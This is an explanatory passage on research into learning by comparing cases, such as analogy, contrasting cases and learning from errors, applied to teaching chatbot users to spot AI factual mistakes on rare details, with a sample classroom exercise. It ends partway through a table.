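The idea of alignment comes mainly from the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy, set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). On this theory, people who draw an analogy match the relations between things and mostly ignore what the things are like. They can match an army to a ray because each plays the same part in its story, even though the two do not resemble each other. The rules for matching depend only on the form of the relations, so they should work the same way in medicine, warfare or any other subject.

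Gentner also proposed that people prefer relations that hang together, especially when causes link them, to a scatter of separate resemblances. This preference lets an analogy supply something new. The fortress story contains a complete chain of cause and effect, and the radiation problem contains only the beginning of one:

Fortress: BECAUSE [ cannot take one route (whole army), take many routes (small groups) ]

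Tumour: BECAUSE [ cannot take one route (strong ray), ? ]

Once a person has matched the army to the ray, they can use the rest of the fortress chain to fill the gap in the ray problem, so small groups on many roads become weak rays on many paths. When both stories are complete, matching them shows the learner the chain they share, which is the schema.

Alfieri and colleagues also considered another explanation, that comparing may simply help learners understand the particular cases better. A student who has thought about why the general and the fire chief both spread their forces may know the two stories very well without having formed a general pattern. If learners form a schema, comparing should help most on far transfer, where they have to adapt the lesson. If they only understand the cases better, it should help only on near transfer, where the same solution works unchanged in a new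 case. The 57 experiments that Alfieri and colleagues reviewed did not settle the question, because the pattern in mathematics was the reverse of the pattern elsewhere.

### What Gick and Holyoak found in 1983

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first tried to get students to form the schema from a single story. Some students summarised the story, some read a sentence stating its principle, and some saw a diagram of it. None of these aids made students much more likely to solve the radiation problem unprompted.

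The experimenters then gave students two stories. In the main test, 51 students who had read two stories with the converging solution did better than 94 who had not, by 0.65 standard deviations in Alfieri and colleagues' calculation. (This measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores.) For a puzzle that people either solve or don't, a d of 0.65 means roughly three times the odds of solving it, which would raise a solution rate of 20% to about 45%.

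Students who read two stories also described how the stories were alike, and the experimenters sorted these descriptions into three levels by how much of the shared solution they contained. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) recount that students with better descriptions were more likely to solve the radiation problem, both before and after the hint. We would expect this if the schema helped students solve the problem, but the evidence is weak, because able or careful students would probably write better descriptions and solve more puzzles anyway.

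A further experiment provides a better test. All 143 students read the fortress and fire stories, studied them for five minutes, and then described the similarities from memory. For about half, each story ended with an extra sentence in which the general or the fire chief credited success to the principle of using many small forces from different directions. Before any hint, 45 of the 73 students with the extra sentence solved the radiation problem (62%), compared with 28 of the 70 without it (40%). The experimenters chose who got the sentence, so differences in ability probably don't explain the gap. The same sentence had helped little when students read only one story. Stating the principle seems to help once the learner has two cases to connect it to.

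Students who read two stories see the solution twice, so their advantage may come partly from the extra reading. Catrambone and Holyoak controlled for this in their first experiment. One group compared two converging stories, while the other compared one converging story with an unrelated story about wine merchants, so both groups put the same effort into comparing. The advantage fell to 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.81, which includes no effect.

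Alfieri and colleagues list five other later experiments on the converging solution, and the six estimates range from 0.15 to 0.74. Their average, weighted by precision, is about 0.43. The six experiments are not exact repeats of the 1983 experiment, but together they suggest that its figure of 0.65 was on the high side.

Some of the 1983 students may have used the stories because the radiation problem came straight after them in what was plainly the same study. Needham and Begg (1991) point out that Spencer and Weisberg also gave people two stories, but saw no unprompted transfer when a new experimenter presented the problem in a different ink and typeface.

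### Negotiators and contingent contracts

The fortress experiments used a single problem-solving strategy in a laboratory. Gentner, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Leigh Thompson took the method to business schools, where they taught people to use contingent contracts, which are agreements whose terms depend on how a future event turns out. These contracts are useful when two sides disagree about what will happen.

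Suppose a consultant wants 10% of whatever a project saves a client. The consultant expects savings of $1 million and asks for $100,000, while the client expects $200,000 and offers $20,000. Untrained negotiators tend to split the difference at $60,000, which each side sees as a $40,000 loss. If the client instead agrees to pay 10% of the actual savings, the consultant expects to receive $100,000 and the client expects to pay $20,000. Both can happily sign without settling the disagreement that blocked a fixed price, because each is betting on its own forecast.

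In the basic experiment, learners read two short cases that illustrate the strategy in different settings. Half write about what the cases have in common, and the other half write about each case separately. Everyone then negotiates face to face on a third problem, usually with a partner who had the same training. The experimenters count how many of the deals use the strategy.

*Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999) found that business students who drew an analogy between two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy the cases illustrated as students who got the same cases separately. In the paper's other experiment, undergraduates with analogy training proposed better strategies and fewer compromises than those without it.

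In 2003 the three researchers reported three more experiments with novice negotiators. In the first, learners who compared cases did better than learners who had no cases to study. In the second, they did better than learners who studied the same two cases separately (d = 0.58, with 64 learners in each group). The researchers concluded from the third that learners who got more help with comparing used the strategy more often in a live negotiation, but Alfieri and colleagues calculate a d of 0.07 for that experiment, which is close to zero.

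The two summaries probably differ because they cover different comparisons and outcomes. Alfieri and colleagues measured 40 learners who compared cases against 80 others, and combined tests of understanding with tests of performance. The original conclusion was about negotiation performance alone, and how it rose as learners received stronger support. A gain limited to the best-supported learners, or to the negotiated deals, would appear in that trend but look smaller in the overall average. The experiment was also too small to be decisive, since the interval around 0.07 runs from −0.30 to 0.43.

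*Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003) added a group with no training. Teams that compared the two cases used the strategy more often than teams that analysed the same cases one at a time, and the latter did no better than the untrained teams. This may be the most useful result in the series for a teacher who plans to show people examples of AI mistakes, although the teams in the study were learning to negotiate.

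*Analogical Encoding* gives the fullest account of what happens during training. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2004) worked with 124 management consultants on a negotiation course, most of whom spent 45 to 60 minutes on the materials. Of the 32 pairs who had compared the cases, 19 (59%) agreed a contingent contract, as did 10 of the 30 pairs (33%) who had studied each case separately. The 26-point gap is large, but with so few pairs, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 50 points.

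Fewer than one in five of the consultants who studied the cases separately saw any link between them, although one case came right after the other and illustrated the same idea. These were experienced people whose job is to apply old lessons to new clients. Users who see AI mistakes days apart and on unrelated subjects seem even less likely to compare them.

Before negotiating, the consultants also had to recall an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience. The comparison group's examples scored 1.25 for how well they fitted the principle, on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.82 for the others. Many of the consultants probably knew of "value billing", a type of contingent contract in which their firm charged a low fee with a bonus that depended on results, but most of those who thought of it were in the comparison group.

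This result helps to rule out the explanation that comparing two cases only teaches people to notice the right features in whatever they meet next. That could not improve their access to experiences they had stored years earlier, whereas the schema account predicts this improvement. The consultants could have made their examples up, but those who gave a source that the researchers could check had the best-fitting examples, and those who gave no source had the worst. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that comparing only deepens understanding of the cases, because a consultant who understands one case thoroughly also has a better starting point for searching their memory.

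The consultants' deals give the schema account only modest support. Pairs who had written better descriptions of the principle were slightly more likely to agree on a contingent contract, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Stating a principle is quicker than having people work it out from cases, but Gentner and colleagues found that students were more likely to use a stated principle if they had compared it with a case. They gave each of 106 MBA students one case and a written description of contingent contracts, on consecutive pages. Half the students compared the two, and half considered each separately. Of the pairs who had compared them, 12 of 27 (44%) agreed a contingent contract, compared with 5 of the 26 other pairs (19%). Almost none of the students who considered them separately noticed that the case was an example of the principle. When the students wrote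 down what they had learnt, 77% of this group gave general advice, such as aiming for a win-win deal, compared with 31% of the comparison group.

Short exercises other than comparing cases also work. Rattley's doctoral thesis, *Promoting the transfer of domain principle knowledge through brief example training*, found that several kinds of brief training with examples helped people use negotiation strategies. The same methods did much less to make people aware of ethical issues. Teaching people when to doubt an AI may be more like teaching them to notice an ethical problem than teaching them to negotiate, since in both cases people get no cue that the lesson applies. This is only a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that the negotiation results will carry over in full.

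### How large the effect is

Alfieri and colleagues gathered 57 experiments in which some learners compared cases and others did something else. The subjects ranged from children learning the names of objects to adults learning algebra, and none of the experiments concerned AI. When each experiment counted once, the average advantage of comparing was 0.60 standard deviations (95% interval 0.47 to 0.72). The average was 0.50 when they counted all 336 tests, which gives more weight to experiments with many tests. About 60% of the variation between experiments reflected real differences rather than sampling error. The effect depended partly on what learners had to look for, whether a teacher explained the principle afterwards, and how soon they were tested.

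The benefit also depended on what the other group did:

| What the other group did | Share of tests | d in favour of comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Studied the same cases one after another | 60% | 0.37 |
| Had ordinary lessons or solved problems | 9% | 0.49 |
| Studied nothing | 19% | 0.69 |
| Studied at least one unrelated case | 7% | 0.82 |
| Studied a single relevant case | 5% | 0.92 |

The top row isolates the effect of comparing because it is the only one where both groups saw the same material. The effects in the lower rows also include the benefit of seeing more examples or more relevant ones. A d of 0.37 means the average learner who compared would outscore about 64% of those who studied the cases in sequence. The average d of 0.60 corresponds to about 73%.

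Even 0.37 may be too high, because positive results are easier to publish. Experiments in the more influential journals averaged 0.59 and those in other journals 0.73, while the six from conference proceedings averaged 0.28. Conference papers are often quicker to publish and less selective, so their average may be closer to the true effect. But six experiments are too few to show this, and they may have differed from the journal experiments in subject or quality.

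Alfieri and colleagues tried to rule out publication bias with a *fail-safe number*. They calculated that 2,795 unpublished experiments would have to exist before the average stopped being statistically significant. This shows that the true effect is unlikely to be exactly zero, but not that it is near 0.60. If there were 57 unpublished experiments of similar size with an average effect of zero, the overall average would drop to about 0.30, and the fail-safe number would hardly change. The method also assumes that the missing experiments average zero, when some may have found that comparing did harm.

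The size of the experiments is more informative. If journals mostly print positive results, small experiments will tend to report larger effects than big ones, because a small experiment needs a large effect to reach significance. Alfieri and colleagues' list fits this pattern. The 25 experiments with fewer than 50 learners have a simple average effect of about 0.85. The eight with more than 150 learners have an average of about 0.26, and two of them found slightly negative effects. Bias may not be the only reason, because three of the eight large experiments taught mathematics, where effects were generally smaller, and several of the small ones tested children or used pictures.

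Much of the evidence also comes from one research group. Gentner, whose theory predicts the benefit, is an author of 26 of the 57 experiments. The simple average effect in those 26 is about 0.78, compared with 0.54 in the other 31. Her group may have been better at designing cases that align well, or may have studied material that suits the method. Either way, a teacher trying the method for the first time is unlikely to get results as strong as hers.

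Judging from these figures, it seems reasonable to expect an effect between 0.2 and 0.4 from comparing cases rather than studying the same cases in sequence. This estimate applies to tests that mostly came straight after the lesson. An effect of this size would still be worth having, because comparing takes little extra effort. The cases are the same and only the question changes, and the consultants who compared cases spent no longer on their materials than those who did not.

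## Looking for what cases share and for what separates them

The fortress story and the fire story have the same solution, and students learnt it by asking how the stories were alike. Teachers can also pair cases because they differ. *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) gives the example of dressmaker's shears. Someone who sees only the shears may not notice that one finger hole is larger than the other, or that the blades sit off-centre. These features stand out next to a barber's scissors, and the learner can then ask what they are for. The larger hole takes two or three fingers, and the off-centre blades can rest on the table during cutting. Psychologists call cases chosen to differ in the feature the learner should notice *contrasting cases*.

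According to *The development of category learning strategies* (2009), which studied adults and children learning new categories, people use separate mental processes to find what the members of a category share and to find what sets them apart from non-members. A person learning when to doubt an AI needs to find both what the doubtful cases share and how they differ from the rest.

Suppose a teacher shows only mistakes, such as the wrong dates for the museum and the village library. Both answers are fluent, both give an exact date, and both concern a detail that few web pages state. The learner can't tell which of these features signals a mistake without also seeing correct answers, which may share them. A learner who decides to distrust fluent answers with exact dates will reject many correct ones.

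Pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that is just as fluent rules out fluency as the warning sign. But a single contrast covers only one topic, so the learner may conclude that the AI is bad at questions about museums. Adding a similar mistake on an unrelated subject shows that the problem isn't limited to museums.

### What each kind of comparison teaches

In *Comparisons promote a tradeoff between generalization and individuation*, Ichien and Kan had 352 people look at pairs of paintings, each pair by a single artist. Some people typed a similarity between the two paintings and others typed a difference. Everyone then judged whether each of 24 new paintings was by one of the artists whose work they had seen. The people who had looked for similarities did better, with a d′ of 1.01 against 0.77, and the two groups were about equally inclined to say yes. In a second experiment, the people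 who had looked for differences were better at recognising the particular paintings they had seen.

Remembering particular examples helps little in judging AI answers, because the next answer will be new. The differences worth looking for are those between right and wrong answers, not those between two wrong answers.

The order of practice affects which comparisons people make. A teacher can show several wrong answers in a row and then several right ones (*blocking*), or mix them together (*interleaving*). Blocking makes it easier to compare members of the same category, and interleaving makes it easier to compare members of different ones. Ichien and Kan cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Brunmair and Richter, which found that blocking works better when items differ a good deal both within and between categories, while interleaving works better when all the items look much alike. Right and wrong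 answers from the same chatbot look much alike, so mixing them should help, although this is an inference from results with other materials, such as paintings.

Comparing only cases that match can also make people generalise too far. In the third experiment of *Comparison versus reminding* (Tullis and Goldstone, 2016), 46 people studied pairs of proverbs with the same meaning but different imagery. One group saw each pair side by side and typed what the two proverbs had in common. The other group saw one proverb at a time and typed any earlier one with the same meaning. Both groups then picked out new proverbs whose meaning matched something they had studied.

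Both groups accepted about the same share of matching proverbs, but the side-by-side group accepted nearly twice as many non-matching ones. It was worse at telling matches from non-matches (d′ of 1.00, against 1.53 for the other group) and readier to say yes (c of −0.16, against 0.24). Someone who learnt about AI mistakes in this way might see the pattern of a mistake in answers that were fine.

Pairing may not have caused the weaker results. The more successful group also had to recall the earlier proverbs from memory and saw unrelated proverbs in between, and Tullis and Goldstone suggest that both helped. That group's method also depends on the learner finding the link. When explicitly told to look for connections, people linked 73% of the later proverbs to an earlier one, usually the right one. The management consultants who studied negotiation cases separately were not told to do this,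 and few saw the link.

### Finding the difference that matters

The simplest contrast is a *near miss*, a pair of cases identical except for one crucial difference. A near miss might pair the fortress story with one in which the general finds a road without mines and sends the whole army down it. Gick and Paterson (1992), in *Do contrasting examples facilitate schema acquisition and analogical transfer?*, studied whether contrasts help people form a schema and use it on new problems. Smith and Gentner (2014), in *The Role of Difference-Detection in Learning Contrastive Categories*, cite that work as evidence that comparing near misses improves learning.

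Smith and Gentner argue that near misses are useful because the two cases are easy to line up and leave little to notice besides the difference between them. In an experiment they mention, people compared a correct skeleton with one that contained an error, and they found the error faster when both skeletons faced the same way than when one was a mirror image.

Most categories differ in many ways. Smith and Gentner tested whether listing similarities first would help people find the difference that matters. They asked 152 people online to read about two systems. In one pair, cancer cells make growth hormones, which lead the body to make more cancer cells, which make more hormones. Healthy cells release chemicals that slow growth, so their numbers settle. The important difference is that the first system feeds its own growth (positive feedback) and the second restrains it (negative feedback).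 But the descriptions also differ in their hormones and in whether the cells are healthy.

Half the participants wrote down similarities before a difference, and the other half wrote only a difference. The important difference appeared in 57% of the first group's answers and 28% of the second's. People who found it later classified 79% of new examples correctly, against 52% for those who did not.

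The instruction to start with similarities improved classification much less than these figures suggest. It raised scores by about 8 points by helping people notice the difference, but Smith and Gentner's analysis also contains a separate effect of about −5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Together, the two effects imply that the group that started with similarities scored only about 3 points higher overall. Much of the 27-point gap may reflect the kind of reader who notices such differences. Even with the better instruction, 43% of people missed the difference, so a teacher can't count on learners to find it on their own.

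### Contrasting cases followed by an explanation

Schwartz and Bransford's answer was to have students study contrasts before hearing a lecture that explained them. The students, who were learning how memory works, were given simplified results from classic psychology experiments, such as lists of the events that six people mentioned when describing a visit to the doctor. They looked for patterns and graphed them. They might notice that people who had read a story about a patient forgot most of its unusual details but remembered that he had left his wallet behind. The lecture then explained that people remember obstacles to a goal.

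In the first experiment, 21 undergraduates analysed the cases for one group of ideas. For a second group, they read about the same kind of studies with the patterns already pointed out. They all heard the same lecture covering both groups. A week later they averaged 93% on true-or-false questions, whichever way they had prepared. But when they had to predict the results of a new experiment, they mostly used the ideas whose cases they had analysed. In the same way, a person might correctly mark "AI can sound sure and be wrong" as true and still accept the next fluent mistake, so a quiz at the end of a lesson would not reveal the problem.

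The second experiment compared analysing cases before reading a chapter with reading a chapter and summarising it. The 18 graduate students reported spending similar amounts of time on each, roughly one and a half to two hours. Analysing cases again led to more predictions. Students used an idea 44% of the time when they had overlooked the pattern in the cases and only read about it later, compared with 26% when they had written the idea into their own summary. Noticing some of the contrasts seems to have prepared students to understand others.

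The third experiment tested whether students needed both the cases and the explanation. It divided 36 students into three groups, which spent equal time on the material:

| What the students did | Share of possible predictions they made |
|---|---|
| Analysed the cases, then heard a lecture | 43.8% |
| Analysed the cases twice | 16.7% |
| Summarised a chapter, then heard a lecture | 14.6% |

Drawing graphs is unlikely to have helped simply by teaching students what a good prediction looks like, because all the students graphed the results for some of the ideas, and the advantage appeared only for those ideas. However, the groups were small, with about 12 students each in the last experiment. No group worked through the same raw data one case at a time, so the benefit could come from active work as much as from contrast.

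Schwartz and Bransford also had no group that heard the explanation before analysing the cases. Schwartz later tested the order in physics lessons for 128 adolescents. Some learnt the concepts and formulas, such as the one for density, and then practised on contrasting cases. Others had to invent a formula from the same cases and heard the explanation afterwards. Both groups learnt to use the formulas equally well. Schwartz concluded that telling students first can undermine their grasp of the underlying structure, which they need to apply the lesson elsewhere.

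### How far to trust the averages

The 2013 meta-analysis by Alfieri and colleagues seems to give simple advice on what to ask learners and when to state the principle:

| Feature of the lesson | Average d in favour of comparing | 95% interval | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learners looked for similarities** | 0.68 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 198 |
| **Learners looked for both** | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.36 | 131 |
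| **Learners looked only for differences** | −0.19 | −0.30 to −0.07 | 7 |
| **Teacher stated the principle afterwards** | 1.18 | 0.93 to 1.44 | 29 |
| **Teacher stated the principle beforehand** | 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.50 | 57 |
| **Teacher did not state the principle** | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.54 | about 250 |

The table shows larger average effects for asking only for similarities and for stating the principle at the end, but each row averages a different set of experiments. The experiments that asked only for similarities also used different subject matter, learners and tests from those that asked for both similarities and differences, and any of these could have produced the gap. Alfieri and colleagues found that the pattern held after they accounted for other features they had recorded, but they could not account for unrecorded ones. Many of the test results also came from the same learners, so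 the uncertainty is greater than the intervals suggest.

The figure for differences alone is the least trustworthy, because all seven tests come from one algebra experiment, which Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2017) ran and describe in *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction*. Its 236 pupils had little experience of solving equations. Those who had tried algebra before learnt more from comparing two solution methods than from studying them one at a time. Those who had never tried it learnt less from comparing and got through less of the material. In a similar study by the same researchers, with less content and 30 more minutes, beginners no longer did worse when comparing. The negative figure may therefore reflect overloaded beginners more than any harm from looking for differences. Both methods in each pair were also correct, so the pupils were not learning to tell correct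 methods from incorrect ones.

Alfieri and colleagues put Schwartz and Bransford's experiments in the row for similarities, although the experiments were meant to help students notice distinctions. That row contains all 29 tests in which the teacher stated the principle afterwards. Leaving out those 29 tests lowers the average from 0.68 to about 0.59 if every test counts equally.

The figure of 1.18 also comes entirely from those 29 tests. Alfieri and colleagues write that all of them come from Schwartz and Bransford's paper, but their own list of experiments gives the same code to parts of two other papers. The average is lower than the effect in any of Schwartz and Bransford's three experiments (1.46 to 1.77), which suggests that it includes some results from those other papers. Either way, it comes from very few papers. It seems reasonable to state the principle after the comparison, especially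 as Schwartz's physics lessons also support this, but not to expect an effect of that size.

Most of the tests in the meta-analysis measured whether learners understood one idea, not whether they could tell two apart. Looking for similarities may be enough to understand one idea, but a user of AI has to tell right answers from wrong ones. Alfieri and colleagues suggest that teachers start with similarities and then move on to differences, for example by asking why a cactus and yeast belong to the same broad group of living things, and then why one is a plant and the other a fungus.

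### Learning from mistakes

A lesson about AI errors has to show people wrong answers, and research in other subjects suggests that wrong examples help only a little on average. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 177 results from 42 papers. Learners who studied examples containing errors outperformed those who studied correct examples or solved problems by only 0.136 standard deviations. This means the average learner with wrong examples would outscore about 55% of the others.

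Wrong examples helped more when the lesson explained the error or prompted learners to explain it themselves. A slideshow of chatbot mistakes that doesn't explain why each one happened is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

### An exercise with AI answers

The following exercise, which nobody has tested, illustrates how to apply these findings to AI answers. It covers one kind of mistake and uses only two pairs, because the algebra beginners struggled when they had too much to compare.

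The first pair consists of one right answer and one wrong one, which the teacher labels:

| Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Bob Marley was born on 6 February 1945 in Nine Mile, a village in Jamaica. | Right |
| Bob Marley's home became a museum on 11 May 1987 in Kingston, the capital of Jamaica. | Wrong (the year was 1986) |

Google's system did give 1987 for the museum, but the wording here is invented so that the two answers are close in length, tone and detail. Like the two skeletons that face the same way, they are easy to line up. The teacher asks three questions:

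1. How are these two answers alike? Include the way they are written.
2. Could you have told from the wording which one was wrong?
3. How many web pages would you expect to state each of these facts?

The second question should help learners see that the wording doesn't help them. The third points them to a difference they can find without knowing the verdict. Thousands of pages give Marley's date of birth, while few give the museum's opening date, and some of those disagree.

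The second pair consists of two mistakes from different subjects, about an invented village and an invented motorcycle:

| Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The public library in Wennick opened on 3 March 1908 after a gift from a local mill owner. | Wrong (the year was 1911) |
| The rear axle nut on the Corvane 125 motorcycle needs tightening to 62 newton metres. | Wrong (the figure is 90) |

The teacher now asks what these two answers have in common, and then which of those things are also true of the answer about Marley's birth. Learners can go through their list and cross out whatever the correct answer shares:

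| Feature | Library | Motorcycle | Museum | Marley's birth (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smooth, confident wording** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **An exact figure or date** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **About a historical event** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **A detail that few pages state** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the last feature appears in all three mistakes and not in the correct answer. Without the motorcycle example, learners might have thought the problem was with history. Without the example of Marley's date of birth, they might have blamed confident wording or exact figures.

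The teacher then states the principle:

> An AI writes just as smoothly when it has little information. Exact details that few sources are likely to give need the most care. You can check one by opening a source and looking for the detail itself. If you can't find it, the answer is unconfirmed, but not necessarily false.

The test uses new topics, mixes right and wrong answers in a random order, and keeps the wording equally polished. Learners mark each answer either "use it" or "check it first". Four of the answers might be these, the second and third about invented places:

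| Answer | Verdict | What the principle recommends |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical symbol for gold is Au, which comes from the Latin word *aurum*. | Right | Use it |
| The Torbeck footbridge reopened on 9 June 2004 after eleven months of repairs. | Wrong | Check it first |
| The cinema in Lower Hesley had 340 seats when it first opened its doors. | Right | Check it first |
| An astronaut standing on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. | Wrong | Use it |

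The third answer is included to show that rare details are sometimes right. Checking it takes the learner a minute, and counts as rejecting a correct answer if the teacher calculates d′. The principle fails on the fourth answer, a popular myth, because a false claim can appear on many pages. The teacher should also give a similar test before the lesson, to compare d′ and c before and after.

Before giving the exercise, a teacher should check that the AI fails more often on rare details than on common ones, by asking it a few dozen questions with known answers of each kind.

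### If the wrong examples are badly written

Suppose the teacher had illustrated the museum mistake with "bob marley museum open in 1987 i think, its in kingston", and had written all the other wrong answers in the same style. The wrong answers would then differ from the right ones in both how rare the detail is and how bad the writing is. The bad writing is far easier to see, so learners would probably conclude that badly written answers are wrong and well-written ones are right. This rule would be correct for every example in the lesson.

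Chatbots seldom write badly, so outside the lesson a learner who trusted well-written answers would accept nearly all of them. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, they would accept the mistakes as readily as the correct answers. They could end up worse off than before, because the lesson would have reinforced their habit of trusting good writing.

The opposite error is to make the wrong answers polished and the right ones plain. Participants in *Reversing the Truth Effect* learned to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood when it was one in training. Learners who did the same with a chatbot would doubt its well-written answers, most of which may be correct.

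Learners can also rely on differences in length, confident phrases or links, so the teacher has to match the examples on these. If only the correct examples had links, learners could do well in the exercise by trusting any answer with a link, without opening one.

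## Why lessons often fail to carry over

A learner could judge every AI answer correctly in a comparison exercise and still accept the next wrong date an AI gives them. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe learning, retrieval and mapping as the main processes in solving problems by analogy, and a lesson can fail at any of them. Some learners never form the schema. Others form it but don't think of it when they need it, or think of it and apply it wrongly.

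A teacher has to know which of these has happened, because they need different remedies. Learners who saw no link between two cases, like most of the consultants who studied the cases separately, need a better comparison. More cases will do little for learners who know the rule but don't think of it when using a chatbot.

### Knowing a story without using it

In one of Gick and Holyoak's 1980 experiments, 27 students memorised three stories for what they thought was a memory test. The fortress story came between one about wine merchants and one about identical twins. After a short break, the students tried the radiation problem. Twelve of them also read in the instructions that one of the stories might give them a hint, but not which one.

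Of the 12 students given the hint, 11 (92%) solved the problem. Only 3 of the 15 without it (20%) did, and 2 of those 3 gave partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Yet both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well. Students with the hint had written down an average of 32.1 of its 43 details, and those without it 33.5. The experiment was small, but a 72-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

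The next experiment made the link easier to see by dropping the other two stories. Of 37 students, 16 solved the problem before any hint, 12 solved it only after a hint, and 9 never did. The 12 knew enough to solve it but hadn't thought to use what they knew. The 9 either hadn't understood the story well enough or couldn't work out how it applied. Twenty of the 37 had already spent ten minutes on the radiation problem when they read the story, and they were no more likely to notice the connection than the other 17.

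The hint may have worked so well because there were only three stories. Gick and Holyoak point out that students could have tried each in turn, which nobody can do with everything they remember. Bauernschmidt likens using an old analogy to remembering to carry out an intention, such as posting a letter on the way home. Checking an AI's answer seems similar, because the user has to remember to do it while thinking about something else.

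### Being reminded by the topic

People think of past cases, but often the wrong ones. Catrambone and Holyoak note that beginners in statistics or computer programming often use one worked example as a guide to the next. They do this much less when the two cases come from different subjects and look unlike each other.

Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, give the example of a drone maker considering charging customers by the flying hour while it keeps and maintains the drones. Many managers would think of cheap razors and expensive blades, because both businesses involve a durable product and repeated payments. Rolls-Royce's practice of charging airlines for each hour a jet engine runs is a much closer match, because there too the manufacturer owns the machine and pays for repairs.

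A reminder of this sort could make a user trust an AI too much. Someone who asks a chatbot for a minor footballer's birthday may remember that it was right about last year's cup final, but not that it was wrong about a museum. The museum error is the better guide, because that question, like the one about the birthday, asked for a detail that few pages state.

Goldwater et al. (2021) observe that people in laboratory studies rarely think of cases that share only a principle with the current one, but that the history of science contains many useful analogies between distant subjects. Expertise may explain part of the difference, since experts seem to have less trouble than novices recalling cases by their structure.

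### Comparing cases when the need arises

Teachers usually ask learners to compare cases during the lesson, long before they need to use what they learn. In *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) tested whether comparing two new cases could also help people recall an old one. In the first of their five experiments, management consultants recalled better examples from their own careers after comparing two negotiations.

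The second found the same with 36 accounting students. The third added a second negotiating strategy and a group who read only one case. Examples recalled by the 18 MBA students who compared two cases averaged 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.50 both for students who read two cases separately and for those who read one, so a second case helped only when students compared it with the first.

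People could have invented their examples in these experiments, so the fourth experiment supplied the cases they would later try to recall. In it, 73 undergraduates read seven short negotiations, one of which involved a contingent contract. Two others resembled later cases only on the surface. For instance, one was about two sisters with a gardening shop, and a later case was about two brothers with a farm. After half an hour of other tasks, everyone read two new contingent contracts and tried to recall a matching case.

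| | Recalled the case with the same structure | Recalled a case that only looked similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Compared the two new cases** | 27% | 30% |
| **Read the new cases separately** | 6% | 78% |

The students who read the cases separately had to recall a match after each one, so they had two chances, while the students who compared the cases had one. That probably inflates the 78%. It also makes the 6% more striking, because a second chance should have helped them find the right case. Even among the students who compared the cases, nearly three-quarters did not find the right case.

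Gentner and colleagues explain the result with a computer model of memory called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". The model first does a quick, crude search for stored cases that share features with the new one, then checks the structure of the few best matches. Every case gets the same total weight, spread over its features, so a schema with few features puts more weight on each.

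Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that every case has four structural features and five surface features. Each case's features have equal weights whose squares add up to 1, so each of the nine weighs 1/3. A schema has only the four structural features, so each weighs 1/2. To measure how strongly two items match, we multiply their weights for each feature they share and add the results. Two cases with the same structure but different surfaces therefore match at 4 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.44.

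| What the person searches memory with | Old case, same structure | Old case, same surface | Stored schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One new case** | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| **A schema from two new cases** | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

People who face a single new case more readily recall an old case that merely looks similar than one with the same structure. Comparing cases during a lesson helps later because people can store a schema, a general description of the structure the cases share, and they recall it more readily than either old case. People without a stored schema can still form one by comparing two new cases, and then the case that merely looks similar no longer comes to mind.

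The fifth experiment is weaker evidence. In it, 227 undergraduates read the fortress story among four unrelated cases, then worked on the radiation problem and a similar one about putting out a fire. Of those who compared the two problems, 31% solved the radiation problem, against 5% of those who tackled them separately. But only the comparing group was told that one strategy solved both problems, which is a strong hint. The groups were also about equally likely to say they had thought of the fortress story (18% and 14%), so comparing may have helped people solve the problems without reminding them of the story.

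Many chatbot users have already seen chatbots make mistakes, just as the consultants already knew about value billing. Comparing two answers they are unsure about might help them recall those mistakes. This is an inference from research on negotiation. Also, a user reading only one answer has nothing to compare it with.

### Applying the lesson wrongly

People can think of the right case and still use it badly. Puranam and colleagues describe how Kodak executives successfully modelled their camera and film business on razors and blades. The executives later treated digital images as if they were film, and the company never recovered.

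In Puranam and colleagues' own experiment, 199 master's students read two stories and then tried two business problems, each matching one of the stories. The students often failed to recognise the right story but seldom used the wrong one. This suggests that people miss a useful analogy more often than they apply the wrong one, at least when there are only two to choose from.

Gick and Holyoak found that a partial match also makes a lesson harder to use. They rewrote the fortress story so that the general divides his troops to stage a parade, not to attack. Every student who read a story knew it might help with the radiation problem. The problem was fully or partly solved by 76% of those who read the original story, compared with 49% of those who read the parade version and 8% of those who read no story.

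Another group of 45 students had to think of their own ways to capture the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment out over time. Only 3 of the other 21 did so. The idea fails because the rays would still affect healthy tissue as much as the tumour. (The students had to write down every idea they had, so some may not have believed in it.)

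A learner could make the same sort of mistake with the advice to check rare details, copying the action in the lesson without the part that makes it work. For example, they might open the link under the answer about the Marley museum, see that the page is about the museum, and stop without looking for the date.

### Near and far transfer for AI users

Near transfer means using a lesson unchanged on a new case, and far transfer means adapting it. For someone who has learnt to check details that few sources state, this depends on what has changed:

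| What changes | Example | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The topic** | Museums to motorcycle parts | It works unchanged, so this is near transfer |
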